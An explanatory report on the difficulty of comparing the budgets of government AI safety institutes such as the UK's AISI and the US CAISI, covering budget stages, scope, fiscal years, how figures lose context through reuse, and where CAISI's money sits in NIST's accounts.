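# Why the budgets of government AI safety institutes are hard to compare across countries

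## What the institutes are and what a budget figure can mean

AI safety institutes are government-backed bodies that test advanced AI systems and study their risks. The budget figures for the UK's institute, £240 million, and its US counterpart, $10 million, are not comparable because they cover different periods. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology planned its sum for the four financial years from 2026–27 to 2029–30 (DSIT, 2025), while the US sum is for a single year. At about $1.33 to the pound, the exchange rate in Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026), the UK total is about 32 times the US one. Per year, the ratio is roughly eight to one, which is also the ratio in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story.

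A missing time period is fairly easy to spot, but it is harder to notice that one government's figure is a promise while another's is an approved budget, or that a figure leaves out computing power worth more than the cash it includes.

### What the institutes do and where they sit

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes the British, American and Japanese institutes as technical government bodies with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI (not AI policy in general) and no power to regulate. Their central work is evaluation, which means giving an AI system tasks to learn what it can do, for instance whether it could help someone mount a cyberattack or make a chemical weapon. The UK's AI Security Institute tests leading systems before companies release them, advises policymakers, conducts its own research, and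 supports outside research with more than £15 million in grants.

The UK and the United States launched the first institutes in November 2023, at the AI Safety Summit that the UK government held at Bletchley Park. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* describes the British institute as the first state-backed organisation of its kind. Japan, Singapore and the European Union followed in early 2024, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. Canada and South Korea then announced plans for their own. In May 2024, at a second summit in Seoul, the US commerce secretary launched an international network, whose first ten members also included France, Kenya and Australia. None of those three had a named institute when the network first met that November, so a list of network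 members doesn't show how many institute budgets exist.

Most institutes are part of a host body, the department, agency or university whose accounts include their money. The British institute is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The American institute belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is part of the Department of Commerce. The EU has no separate institute. *AI Safety Institutes*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, describes a safety unit within the EU's AI Office, which is mainly a regulator.

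Hosts can also change or become hard to identify. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a news report that the administration planned to move three of the US centre's senior officials, who would then answer to two White House officials. If the Commerce Department keeps paying them, its accounts will include the cost of work it no longer directs.

### Names and initials

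On 14 February 2025 the UK's technology secretary announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute, keeping the initials AISI. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) explained that the new name fitted the institute's focus on dangers such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and that the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

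The American body has changed its name more often. It was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by October 2026 the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). A bill before Congress would rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, restoring the initials CAISI. CAISI is still the most convenient name because most of the budget figures since mid-2025 were published under it.

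CAISI is also the abbreviation of the Canadian AI Safety Institute, so a tracker built on keyword searches can credit Canadian money to the United States or the reverse. It can also list the American body twice under two names, or treat a renamed body as a new one with no earlier funding. Older documents are ambiguous too, because in 2024 writers used "AISI" for the British institute, the American one, and all such institutes in general.

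### The stages a sum passes through

Suppose a government promises at a summit to spend 100 million crowns over five years on a new institute. This is a pledge, which means ministers have announced the money but have not necessarily put it into a budget. The legislature then passes a law permitting up to 20 million a year. In the United States this step is called an authorisation, and it provides no money. Many parliamentary systems have no equivalent. In the first annual budget, the legislature approves 15 million, which is the appropriation. The money goes to the science ministry that hosts the institute. The ministry keeps 3 million for a related programme and plans to give the institute the other 12 million, which is the institute's allocation. Hiring goes slowly, and the institute spends 9 million by the end of the year, which is the outturn.

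| Stage | Invented sum (crowns) | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge | 100 million over five years | What did the government promise? |
| Authorisation | Up to 20 million a year | What level of spending does the law permit? |
| Appropriation | 15 million | How much has the legislature approved for this year? |
| Allocation | 12 million | How much can the institute plan around? |
| Outturn | 9 million | What did the institute actually spend? |

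A journalist could call any of these figures "the institute's budget" and cite an official document in support. Dividing the pledge by five still gives 20 million a year, more than twice what the institute spent.

Accounts of American funding can confuse authorising money with appropriating it. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) distinguishes the two. Congress had appropriated up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, and the bill would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, offered an amendment to raise that to $100 million and then withdrew it. Shortly afterwards, FedScoop wrote that the bill "provides" $20 million a year, although an authorisation cannot provide money. *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute*, an earlier appeal from the advocacy group Center for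 AI Policy, described $10 million as "authorized" for fiscal 2024 in the same passage that complained that the institute lacked formal authorisation.

A fiscal year can also begin before its appropriation is passed. Fiscal 2027 started on 1 October 2026, but on 12 November the Senate Appropriations Committee's bill covering the Commerce Department (2026) was still a committee draft. Congress usually passes temporary laws that continue the previous year's funding in the meantime. Until it passes the full-year law, any figure for CAISI's fiscal 2027 budget is a proposal or a forecast.

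Britain's stages have other names. A Spending Review sets departmental plans for several years; HM Treasury's *Spending Review 2025* (2025) runs to 2028–29 for day-to-day spending and 2029–30 for capital. Parliament then approves each year's money through a Main Estimate, which a Supplementary Estimate later revises, and the department's accounts report the outturn. The sums can change a lot between stages. In its memorandum on the 2025–26 Supplementary Estimate, DSIT put its day-to-day budget at £1,177.5 million, nearly three times the £402.5 million implied by the Spending Review, while its capital budget changed by about 1%. These totals cover the whole department and do not show that AISI's share changed by a similar amount. But DSIT also warns that it may move money between years and programmes in the research plans that contain AISI's £240 million, and that the planned figures will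 not necessarily match outturn.

In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised AISI an additional £120 million without specifying the period it covers. The money is on top of the earlier £240 million, but readers cannot work out how much it adds to the budget in any given year.

### Scope, support in kind, and staff

Two figures at the same stage may still cover different things. A core-scope figure includes only money given to the institute itself, while a wide-scope figure includes all of the host body's spending on the same kind of work, whichever unit does it. For the EU, a core figure would cover the AI Office's safety unit, and a wide one could also include spending in the rest of the office. Much of the work there is enforcing the AI Act, which CAISI has no equivalent of.

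The UK's October 2026 package shows how far narrow and broad counts can differ. In *Budget 2026*, Koopman (2026) reported more than £700 million for AI safety and British tech firms, of which £120 million was for AISI. A separate £40 million was for a National Agentic Security Unit, which is to detect and respond to AI systems that operate outside their intended controls. This work seems close to AISI's, so a broad count might include it, provided that the same department hosts both. The case is weaker for the £70 million centre that will look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure, since its purpose is to defend other systems with AI tools, not to test AI. People will draw this line in different places, but a comparison needs the same line for every country. A core figure for one country can't be properly compared with a broad figure for another, even if both are accurate.

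Budgets also record cash, but an institute may receive much of what it uses in kind, as computing time, model credits, or staff paid by another organisation. The AI Security Institute has priority access to national computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. Adding that sum to its budget would greatly overstate its resources, because it doesn't own the facilities and shares them with other researchers, but counting the access as worth nothing would understate them. In the same October package, OpenAI and Anthropic offered a new AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in model credits, compared with £100 million in public money for the lab itself. Any money value put on such help is an estimate, known as an imputed value, and should be listed separately from cash.

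Staff figures are ambiguous in a similar way. Headcount is the number of people, while full-time equivalent (FTE) adds up the share of a full working week that each person gives to the institute, so four people who each work half the week are a headcount of four and an FTE of two. Secondees, who work at the institute while another organisation employs and often pays them, may be included in either count or in neither. AISI advertises "100+ technical staff", a figure that excludes its policy and operations teams and does not show how many full-time posts it represents.

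### When the year starts

Even annual figures may not cover the same twelve months.

| Financial year | Governments | Usual label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January to 31 December | EU, France, South Korea | The calendar year |
| 1 April to 31 March | UK, Canada, Japan, Singapore | Both years in the UK and Canada (2026–27); the starting year in Japan and Singapore (FY2026) |
| 1 July to 30 June | Australia, Kenya | Both years (2026–27) |
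| 1 October to 30 September | United States | The year in which it ends (fiscal 2026) |

The fiscal-year labels cause more trouble than the dates. US fiscal 2026 ended on 30 September 2026, while Japan's FY2026 runs until the end of March 2027, so the two share only six months. This hardly matters for a body with steady funding, but it can matter for a young institute. If a British budget rose from £20 million in 2025–26 to £40 million in 2026–27, the fair match for US fiscal 2026 would be half of each year's budget, or £30 million. Using either British year alone would give a figure £10 million too low or too high.

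### Who uses the comparisons

Campaigners for more funding have made heavy use of budget figures. The Center for AI Policy's *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers* ranked governments by the totals they had announced, so it compares pledges. Because the EU had given no duration for its sum, the group assumed five years. Assuming three would have made the EU's annual figure two-thirds higher. Other advocates estimate what the work would cost instead of citing foreign budgets. The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimates that CAISI needs at least $84 million a year and puts the centre's current operating budget at $15 million. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an enlarged centre costing $67–155 million a year, plus $155–275 million to set up. These are estimates of need from people who want the centre to grow,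 and they do not belong in a list of actual budgets.

Legislators hear these appeals but have little firm evidence for judging them. When Obernolte withdrew his $100 million amendment, he conceded that it was "not possible right now to know exactly how much money is required", Roll Call reported. A foreign institute's budget is therefore an attractive benchmark. The useful figure for a legislator is an annual appropriation or allocation on core scope, because that is what a legislature decides.

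Checking whether governments kept their summit promises requires comparing the original pledge with the outturn, the amount actually spent, for the same years and scope. An appropriation shows only that the legislature has approved the money. Outturn is published after the financial year closes, so a five-year pledge made in 2024 cannot be fully assessed before about 2029, and any earlier assessment relies partly on planned spending.

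### The order of work

The steps of a comparison depend on one another, so the order matters:

1. Trace each published figure back to the document it came from, and note its stage, scope and period.
2. Look for the institute's own line in the host body's budget.
3. If the institute has no line, estimate its share from other evidence and label the result as an estimate.
4. Turn multi-year totals into annual figures and line up the financial years.
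5. Count staff on one basis, with part-time workers and secondees treated alike everywhere.
6. Value computing power and model access separately from cash.
7. Convert to one currency, by market rates or by purchasing power, and give the answer as a range. Conversion comes last because the right exchange rate depends on the year in which the money was or will be spent.

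## Tracing published comparisons back to their sources

A headline figure is often republished several times before a reader sees it. For example, a ministry announces a sum, a think tank puts it in a table, a campaign group turns the table into a chart, and a journalist quotes the chart. The number usually stays the same, but qualifiers such as "initial" or "over five years" often get lost. Tracing a figure means following it back to a document from the body that controls the money, or to the earliest source that can be found.

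Three comparisons from the autumn of 2024 are good for practice because they cover much the same institutes, were made within two months of each other, and reach different conclusions. Their figures no longer show what the institutes receive, but some are still in circulation.

### A funding column with several kinds of money

The Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained* is a brief that Alex Petropoulos wrote in September 2024, when the Brussels think tank was still the International Center for Future Generations. It has a table of institutes with a single column for funding:

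| Body | Entry in the funding column |
|---|---|
| UK institute | £100 million, "funding secured until 2030" |
| US institute | $10 million for 2024/25 |
| EU AI Office | €46.5 million, setup funding |
| Singapore's Digital Trust Centre | $37 million, setup funding from 2022 |
| Japan, France | Unclear |

The American entry covers one year, or possibly two. The European and Singaporean entries are one-off sums for setting up a body, with no period given, and the British entry seems to be a total with an end date. Petropoulos left countries that had announced little detail out of the table, including Canada, although the text later gives a Canadian figure of C$50 million over five years.

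Petropoulos relied mainly on desk research, supported by semi-structured interviews (conversations that follow a list of topics but not a fixed script) with institute staff and other researchers. This is a sensible way to learn how a new institute works, but the funding column does not show which sums came from budget documents and which came from conversations.

The British entry is the hardest to interpret. The summary at the top of the brief lists "£100 million secured until 2030" for the UK, which sounds like one sum that must last about six years. In the funding section, however, Petropoulos describes an initial investment of over £100 million plus a commitment to keep the institute's yearly funding at its 2024/25 level until 2030. On the first reading, the institute gets about £17 million a year from 2024 to 2030. On the second, if the yearly funding was the £50 million that CSIS reported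 shortly afterwards, it gets £300 million over those six years, in addition to the initial investment.

The origin of the £100 million supports the longer passage, not the summary. In April 2023 the UK government announced an "initial £100 million" for an expert taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots. IAPS reports that the taskforce was renamed that September and later became the AI Safety Institute, so the £100 million is older than the institute. According to the title of the government's announcement, the taskforce would also help the country "build and adopt" safe AI, which is a wider job than testing. A sum that ministers call initial has no end date, so the year 2030 must belong to the separate promise about yearly funding.

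Singapore's $37 million goes back further still, to a 2021 press release titled *Singapore to Invest S$50 Million Over Next Five Years*. In it, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, and the National Research Foundation promised the money for "digital trust capabilities". The two agencies then put S$50 million into a Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, as IMDA explained when the centre was new. The centre says the grant began on 1 October 2022 and funds its work in general, which includes research on trust technologies beyond AI safety. Singapore designated the centre as its AI safety institute only in May 2024, more than a year and a half into the grant, and Petropoulos noted that the remaining balance was unknown. If the centre spent the money evenly over five years, it had used about two-fifths by the time Petropoulos's brief came out.

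The Singaporean figure has also been published in the wrong currency. Digital Watch's *NTU to set up US$50m centre to advance digital trust technologies* gives the S$50 million grant as US$50 million, which overstates it by about a third. The mistake is easy to make because the centre's own website lists "$50 million" without specifying the currency.

The EU's €46.5 million cannot be traced to the AI Office's founding act, the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024), because the act's article on financing gives no sum. Under that article, the office's officials already work in the parent directorate or move within it. Outside staff are paid from the administrative budget of the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology, and money for operations comes from the part of that programme set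 aside for AI.

Kroet's article *Commission’s staffing and financing of AI Office raises eyebrows in capitals* (2024) describes the minutes of a meeting where the Commission discussed these plans with member states. The Commission wanted about 100 staff and did not expect any additional money within the EU's long-term budget for 2021–2027. Denmark, Finland and Sweden were among the countries that asked how it would redistribute the funds. This is consistent with Petropoulos's remark that the €46.5 million came out of existing budgets, but neither the decision nor Kroet's article contains that figure. Anyone citing it can label it as secondhand until a Commission budget document confirms it. The figure also covers the whole AI Office, which Petropoulos argues in the same brief is not really an AI safety institute.

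### How the £100 million lost its context

A few months before Petropoulos compared these sums, OMFIF, a London think tank that studies central banks and public investors, published *National approaches to AI safety diverge in focus*. A table in it lists $10 million, £100 million and C$50 million in one row without saying what period each sum covers. In the text, Julian Jacobs describes the British sum as an initial investment with ongoing funding to follow, but calls the American one a "total funding package", although Congress decides that money year by year. The text also gives Canada's sum as "$50m", while the table has C$50m, or $36 million. The table's source line is "OMFIF analysis", so readers cannot use it to trace the figures further.

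For its October 2024 overview of the institutes, IAPS took most of the funding column from Petropoulos's brief, which it credited in a footnote. But it changed the British entry to "£100 million until 2030", leaving out the words "funding secured", so the entry can only mean one sum for the whole period. For Canada, IAPS used a speech by the deputy prime minister and listed C$50 million with no period, although Petropoulos had given the period as five years.

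| Source | What the £100 million is |
|---|---|
| UK government, April 2023 | An initial sum for a taskforce |
| OMFIF, text | An initial investment, with ongoing funding to follow |
| OMFIF, table | £100 million |
| Centre for Future Generations, text | An initial investment, plus steady yearly funding until 2030 |
| Centre for Future Generations, table | £100 million, "funding secured until 2030" |
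| IAPS, table | £100 million until 2030 |

Both works that contain text and a table give the full qualification in the text but a shortened version in the table. People copy tables more often than paragraphs, so the shortened version is the one that spreads. It helps to read the surrounding text before using a table's figures.

The copying also makes a figure look better supported than it is. Someone who found £100 million and the year 2030 in both briefs might conclude that two think tanks had confirmed the figure independently, but IAPS took it from Petropoulos, so the match is not further evidence for it. Petropoulos also borrowed from IAPS, basing the table's classification of the institutes' roles on the IAPS overview, which was then unpublished.

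### The ranking that put the United States last

Later in September 2024, the Center for AI Policy converted Petropoulos's totals to dollars and charted them. It concluded that the US had announced less money for its institute than the UK, the EU, Canada or Singapore had for theirs. The group was supporting a point that Representative Haley Stevens had made in the House science committee that month, so the figures were already part of an argument about what Congress should do.

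The footnotes are more informative than the chart. In one, the group cites the Petropoulos brief as the source of the totals and notes that France and Japan had not announced budgets. In another, for a comparison with private investment in AI, it cites Stanford University's AI Index for the investment figures and lists sources for how long each government's funding would last, except for the EU's, which it assumed would last five years. The group could therefore have compared yearly sums, but it based its claim that the US was last on totals.

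The table below uses exchange rates of $1.30 to the pound and $0.72 to the Canadian dollar, which are implied by the conversions in the CSIS paper. For the euro, it uses about $1.10.

| Body | Total | Years | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | $130 million | About 6, on the low reading | $22 million |
| EU AI Office | $51 million | 5 (assumed) | $10 million |
| US institute | $10 million | 1 | $10 million |
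| Singapore's Digital Trust Centre | $37 million | 5 | $7 million |
| Canada's institute | $36 million | 5 | $7 million |

The US is last by a wide margin in total funding, with little more than a quarter of Canada's amount, but in annual funding it is roughly level with the EU and ahead of Canada and Singapore. The UK stays first under either interpretation of its £100 million.

These results are rough, and the US's rank depends on two of the durations. The EU's five years were a guess. If the money had to last only until the end of 2027, when the EU's long-term budget runs out, the EU would have about $13 million a year and would be clearly ahead of the US. The US duration is also uncertain, because a US fiscal year has a single number and "2024/25" could therefore mean fiscal 2024, fiscal 2025 or both. If the $10 million had to cover both years, the US would have $5 million a year and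 would be last again. One year is more likely, because Congress funds the institute annually and the Center for AI Policy had elsewhere attributed the $10 million to fiscal 2024 alone.

The figures also differ in scope. The Singaporean grant pays for a research centre with a wider field than AI safety, and the European sum pays for regulators. Counting only money for AI testing would probably lower both figures and make the US compare better, but the amount can't be calculated from the figures in the chart.

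The Center for AI Policy had anticipated part of this objection, writing that American funding was "middling at best" even on a yearly basis. The recalculation supports that description, but the claim in the post's title, that the US had committed to spend "far less than peers", is much stronger.

Its other reply was that the US invests far more in AI than any other country with an institute, so even with equal budgets, American spending on safety would be small compared with American spending on AI. This argument has some merit, because almost all the developers of the most advanced models are American companies, as the CSIS paper notes, and a government might reasonably spend more on testing when the industry is at home. But private investment is a poor guide to what testing costs. The British institute tests American models too, and that work isn't cheaper just because the developers raised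 their money abroad. The ratio of safety spending to investment is useful in a debate about national priorities, but it doesn't justify ranking institutes by total budget, because it measures something different.

### Budgets that "hover around $10 million"

CSIS published its paper on the international network of institutes in October 2024, about a month after the chart. In it, Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson found "strong similarities in funding and staff size" among the established institutes, with annual budgets that "hover around $10 million". A reader could conclude from the chart that the US was far behind its peers, and from the paper that it was typical of them. Most of the disagreement disappears when both use annual figures.

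The CSIS statement has its own weak points, and the paper is open about several of them. It names three exceptions to the $10 million norm:

- **The UK**, with approximately £50 million ($65 million) a year, "according to CSIS sources".
- **The US**, if Congress agreed to a requested increase of $47.7 million for fiscal 2025.
- **Canada**, with C$50 million over a period that the paper calls unspecified.

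The British figure comes from people CSIS does not name, so outsiders cannot check it or tell whether it was an allocation, a forecast or actual spending. It is still plausible, because the UK later planned to spend £240 million over four financial years. That averages £60 million a year, as one would expect for a growing institute that had been receiving about £50 million. Anyone comparing budgets can use the CSIS figure for 2024 if they state that the source is unnamed and treat the number as approximate.

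The American $47.7 million was a request from the president that Congress had not yet approved. It covered research, standards and testing under President Biden's executive order on AI, not just the institute. Listing it in a table as "US institute, fiscal 2025" would wrongly suggest that Congress had approved the money and that all of it was for the institute.

CSIS and Petropoulos give different sources for Canada's C$50 million, and readers can check both. Petropoulos links the sum to the federal budget for 2024–2029, while CSIS cites a government announcement from April 2024. The announcement probably gave only the sum, while the budget also gave the period it covers. Over five years, the money comes to about US$7 million a year, which puts Canada slightly below the norm in the CSIS paper rather than making it an exception.

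It is also unclear how many budgets the norm describes. Of the network's ten members, Kenya and Australia had no institute, South Korea was still setting up its own, and Petropoulos had just listed the funding of Japan and France as unclear. Excluding those five and the UK, which is an exception to the norm, leaves the US, the EU, Singapore and Canada. For three of these four, working out a yearly figure requires an assumption or a second document. CSIS had spoken to officials and may have known more than it could publish, but readers should not take "around $10 million" as an average of ten known budgets.

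The paper's staff numbers have a similar basis. Allen and Adamson based their estimate of 20 to 30 people at the more established institutes on public statements and private conversations. Private conversations also suggested that the EU AI Office's safety unit had about 50 people. The figure of 100 in Kroet's article does not contradict this, because it covers the whole office.

### The $800 million headline of October 2026

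News reports can merge different kinds of spending just as tables do. On 24 October 2026, four days before the UK Budget, HM Treasury announced a package of AI measures. Reuters put it at around £600 million and ran the story under a headline about $800 million of "AI security funding". The opening sentence is more careful and describes the money as "largely geared towards" defence against health and security threats. The list that follows includes a good deal else:

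| Purpose | £ million |
|---|---|
| Biosecurity initiative | 165 |
| Two cyber defence programmes | 130 |
| AISI | 120 |
| Fund that invests in British AI companies | 60 |
| AI research and procurement contracts | 60 |
| Local AI work under regional mayors | 30 |
| Research on AI's economic effects | 23 |
| Chip design academy | 18 |
| Prize for AI solutions to policy problems | 15 |
| Total | 621 |

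EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) calculates that biosecurity, cyber and AISI receive £415 million, or two-thirds of the listed funding, and everything else receives £206 million. The article notes that the government never presented the combined £621 million as the total of a package. The Treasury spoke only of "hundreds of millions" and put the security measures and the support for British companies under separate headings. Anyone who checks the government's release can quickly see that the headline combines items the government listed separately.

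The term "AI security" here covers protection by means of AI as well as protection from it, so even the £415 million is not a budget for making AI systems safe. The new biosecurity laboratory will use AI to detect biological threats, and the rest of the biosecurity money is for tracking pathogens and developing medical countermeasures. The cyber programmes will also use AI to defend other systems. Only the £120 million for AISI, less than a fifth of the overall total, goes to a body whose job is to test AI systems.

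The comparison with the $10 million for CAISI depends heavily on which figure is used. The headline figure is 80 times as large, while AISI's share of £120 million (about $160 million) is 16 times as large. Even the lower ratio is too high if the £120 million covers several years.

Reuters gives no period for any item on the list. EconoTimes reports that the £23 million for economic research covers three years, so the £621 million total mixes at least one three-year sum with sums for unknown periods. Adding every number in the Treasury's announcement would also count some money twice, because the £165 million for biosecurity includes the £100 million for the laboratory, and one of the cyber programmes includes a £25 million challenge fund for companies. The total is incomplete as well, because the National Cyber Security Centre will receive an unspecified sum to expand in Manchester. The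 total rightly excludes the credits that OpenAI and Anthropic offered, which are not public money.

More outlets repeated the headline than the list. A radio station in Texas and the Pakistani broadcaster Dunya News both ran the Reuters story under that headline, so a search for the $800 million will bring up several pages that all come from one source. Other outlets chose figures that are easier to use. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* gave the £120 million for AISI, converted to $161 million, before the money for the laboratory. Later coverage of the Budget gave a larger total, the more than £700 million that Koopman reported, so the headline figure can differ by £100 million depending on when an article was published.

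### A short source check

Four questions are enough to catch most of these errors:

1. **Who first gave the number?** The best answer is the legislature, ministry or agency that controls the money. If the trail stops at a think tank or an unnamed official, the figure needs a label.
2. **For what period?** If the document gives none, the entry should be "not stated", and any assumed number of years should appear next to the result.
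3. **For which body?** The recipient may be a predecessor, a larger office or a whole package of programmes.
4. **At which stage?** A request, a pledge and an appropriation can all carry the same number in different years.

An article on the website hey.paris calls Australia's commitment of $29.9 million "a fraction of the UK's £100 million". The British figure was an initial pledge to a taskforce, which the government announced in April 2023 with no end date. The Australian figure is in Australian dollars and is for a new institute, and that passage doesn't give the period it covers. The UK probably does spend more, but the two sums aren't enough to tell how much more. A better comparison would start from the UK's planned £240 million for 2026–27 to 2029–30 and the Australian budget document that gives the years for the A$29.9 million.

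## Finding the institute's line in a department's budget

An institute's money is usually part of a much larger host body's accounts. CAISI's $10 million is about 0.5% of NIST's fiscal 2026 budget, and AISI's planned funding for 2025–26 was about 0.4% of what DSIT spent that year. When an amount that small is included in a broader budget line, a reader can miss it or mistake the whole line for the institute's budget. The American and British institutes are the easiest to find because each has an amount next to its name in at least one official document. But the American amount is a ceiling and the British one is a plan for research spending, so neither shows what the institute spent.

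### From NIST's total to CAISI's $10 million

Congress gave NIST $1,847.1 million for fiscal 2026 in the annual law that funds the Commerce and Justice departments and several science agencies. According to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing paper for a July hearing, NIST receives this money through three accounts. One pays for outside manufacturing programmes and another for buildings. The third, Scientific and Technical Research and Services, pays for laboratories, standards work and corporate services, and includes CAISI's money.

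| Level | Fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|
| NIST, all accounts | $1,847.1 million |
| Research and services account | $1,249.2 million |
| The same account without earmarks | $843.9 million |
| AI research and measurement science | No less than $55 million |
| CAISI | Up to $10 million |

Most of the apparent growth in NIST's budget comes from earmarks, which are sums that members of Congress direct to particular projects, in this case projects outside the agency. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a set of slides from the agency's budget and policy offices, shows the total rising by $690 million from fiscal 2025, or about 60%. Earmarks account for $663 million of that increase, while NIST's own research funding fell by $13 million. CAISI's budget stayed at $10 million. Assuming that it grew at the same rate as NIST's would have given an estimate of $16 million.

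The last two rows of the table come from the joint explanatory statement, which the appropriations committees publish alongside the law to show how they want agencies to divide the money. Federal Budget IQ's analysis of the law, *FY26 Appropriations*, quotes both passages. The committees direct "no less than" $55 million to NIST's AI research and measurement work, and "up to" $10 million to expanding that work through CAISI.

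The $55 million is a minimum for NIST's AI spending and the $10 million is a maximum for CAISI, so NIST could spend $60 million on AI, give CAISI $7 million of it, and still meet both conditions. The House Science Committee puts NIST's enacted AI funding for fiscal 2026 at $56 million, slightly above the minimum. If the $10 million is part of the $55 million, as most readers of the statement assume, NIST's other AI work gets at least $45 million.

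### How binding the directions are

An explanatory statement isn't part of the law it explains. In *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), the US Supreme Court held that such guidance does not legally bind an agency when the statute provides only a lump sum. Agencies still have reason to follow it, because they must ask the committees that wrote it for money again the following year.

According to Federal Budget IQ, the fiscal 2026 deal also requires agencies to follow the directions in both the act and the statement, and to get the committees' approval before they cut a listed programme or move its money elsewhere. The legal force of these controls depends on which of them Congress wrote into the act.

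Whether a small sum like CAISI's counts as a listed programme depends on the definition. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* for fiscal 2027 uses a broad definition that covers any item given a dollar amount in an appropriations act or an accompanying report. That statement is for a different bill, but if the same definition applies to NIST, the agency would need the committees' approval before using CAISI's money for something else. Even then, the words "up to" do not oblige NIST to give CAISI the full amount.

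The spend plan, which agencies must submit to the committees within 45 days of the law's enactment, should settle the allocation. Congress passed the law in mid-January 2026. In mid-June, more than eight months into the fiscal year, Gates and Szakal still listed NIST's plan as under review within the executive branch. At that point, the committees had allowed for up to $10 million, and nobody outside government could check how much of it CAISI would get.

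CAISI could also receive more than its budget line shows. IFP, a think tank that wants the centre to grow, estimates that about 70% of NIST's research account is flexible and that the agency's leaders could shift some of it to CAISI. IFP puts the account at about $1.1 billion, which is close to the fiscal 2024 total of $1,080 million, but that total included $223 million in earmarks. Without earmarks, the fiscal 2026 account is $844 million, and 70% of that is about $590 million. This is still far more than CAISI would need, although any money it gained would come from other NIST programmes.

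IFP also mentions smaller sources. Other agencies could pay CAISI for evaluations or lend it staff for free. None of this would appear in the $10 million.

### How CAISI came to have $55 million

The figure most often mistaken for CAISI's budget is the minimum funding for all of NIST's AI work, $55 million. *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire* (Cummings, 2026), an article on a website that helps people find grants, first attributes the whole amount to CAISI, calling it an operating budget and the largest allocation in the centre's history. The article later splits the money into $10 million for CAISI and $45 million for AI research at NIST, and adds that the $10 million equals the amounts for the two previous years. If so, CAISI's allocation was not a record. Someone who read only the first few paragraphs would overstate its budget by a factor of five and a half.

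The website had published a better account a month earlier. *NIST Secures $55 Million for AI Standards and Safety Research* (Almeida, 2026) attributes the total to NIST and gives the same split, but wrongly calls the centre "new", so someone keeping a tracker might start a fresh entry for a body that has existed since 2023.

In April, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations sent House appropriators a letter that correctly shows how the sums are related (ARI, 2026). It lists $1.85 billion for NIST, including $55 million for AI, with $10 million of that for CAISI. However, the letter leaves out "no less than" and "up to", and cites a news article instead of the explanatory statement. It also dates the appropriation to "last year", although Congress passed it in January 2026, so a reader might look for the money in fiscal 2025.

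The $55 million covers a wide scope, so it can still be compared with another host body's total for similar work, but not with AISI's own budget.

A tracker has also listed a much larger figure, $82.7 million, as the American institute's annual budget, citing a NIST budget summary. Comparing it with NIST's total AI funding shows that it can't be right, because Congress enacted only $56 million for all of the agency's AI work in fiscal 2026. The figure was most likely a request. The White House sought an increase of $47.7 million for AI at NIST in fiscal 2025, and subtracting that from $82.7 million leaves exactly $35 million, a plausible amount for NIST's existing AI work at the time. If so, the tracker listed a request as an approved budget and attributed money meant for the whole agency to the institute.

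### Why IFP counts $15 million and FedScoop $10 million

Careful sources also disagree about CAISI's current budget. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* gives $10 million for fiscal 2026 and for each of the two previous years, while IFP puts the operating budget at $15 million. Both figures are reasonable. They differ because FedScoop counts what Congress provided and IFP adds borrowed money.

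The $10 million loan came from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for technology updates across federal agencies. The loan was spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026. IFP does not give the yearly split, but its 2026 total implies $5 million in each year.

| Fiscal year | From Congress | From the loan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $10 million | None | $10 million |
| 2025 | $10 million | $5 million | $15 million |
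| 2026 | Up to $10 million | $5 million | Up to $15 million |

IFP acknowledges that the loan predates the name CAISI and had a narrower purpose than the centre's current mission. It was for developing ways to manage AI risks and test models, so that federal agencies could adopt AI safely. IFP includes it because the work overlaps with what the centre does now. That seems fair for a measure of what CAISI could spend in 2026, but if NIST has to repay the loan from later budgets, a tracker that counts both the loan and those budgets in full will count some of the money twice.

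The choice also affects how fast the centre seems to be growing. IFP compares the $27 million requested for fiscal 2027 with its $15 million baseline, an increase of 80%. But the $27 million is a request for money from Congress, so the comparable figure is the $10 million Congress last provided, and the request would nearly triple it. A table of appropriations should use $10 million, while a table of money available in the year can use $15 million and mention the loan in a note.

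### Requests and authorisations

The president's budget request often gives more detail than the law that follows it, but it is a poor guide to what Congress will do. Congress did not provide the $47.7 million increase requested for fiscal 2025. It funded the whole year with a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that mostly repeats the previous year's amounts. NIST's research funding, excluding earmarks, stayed at $857.2 million, and the institute's stayed at $10 million.

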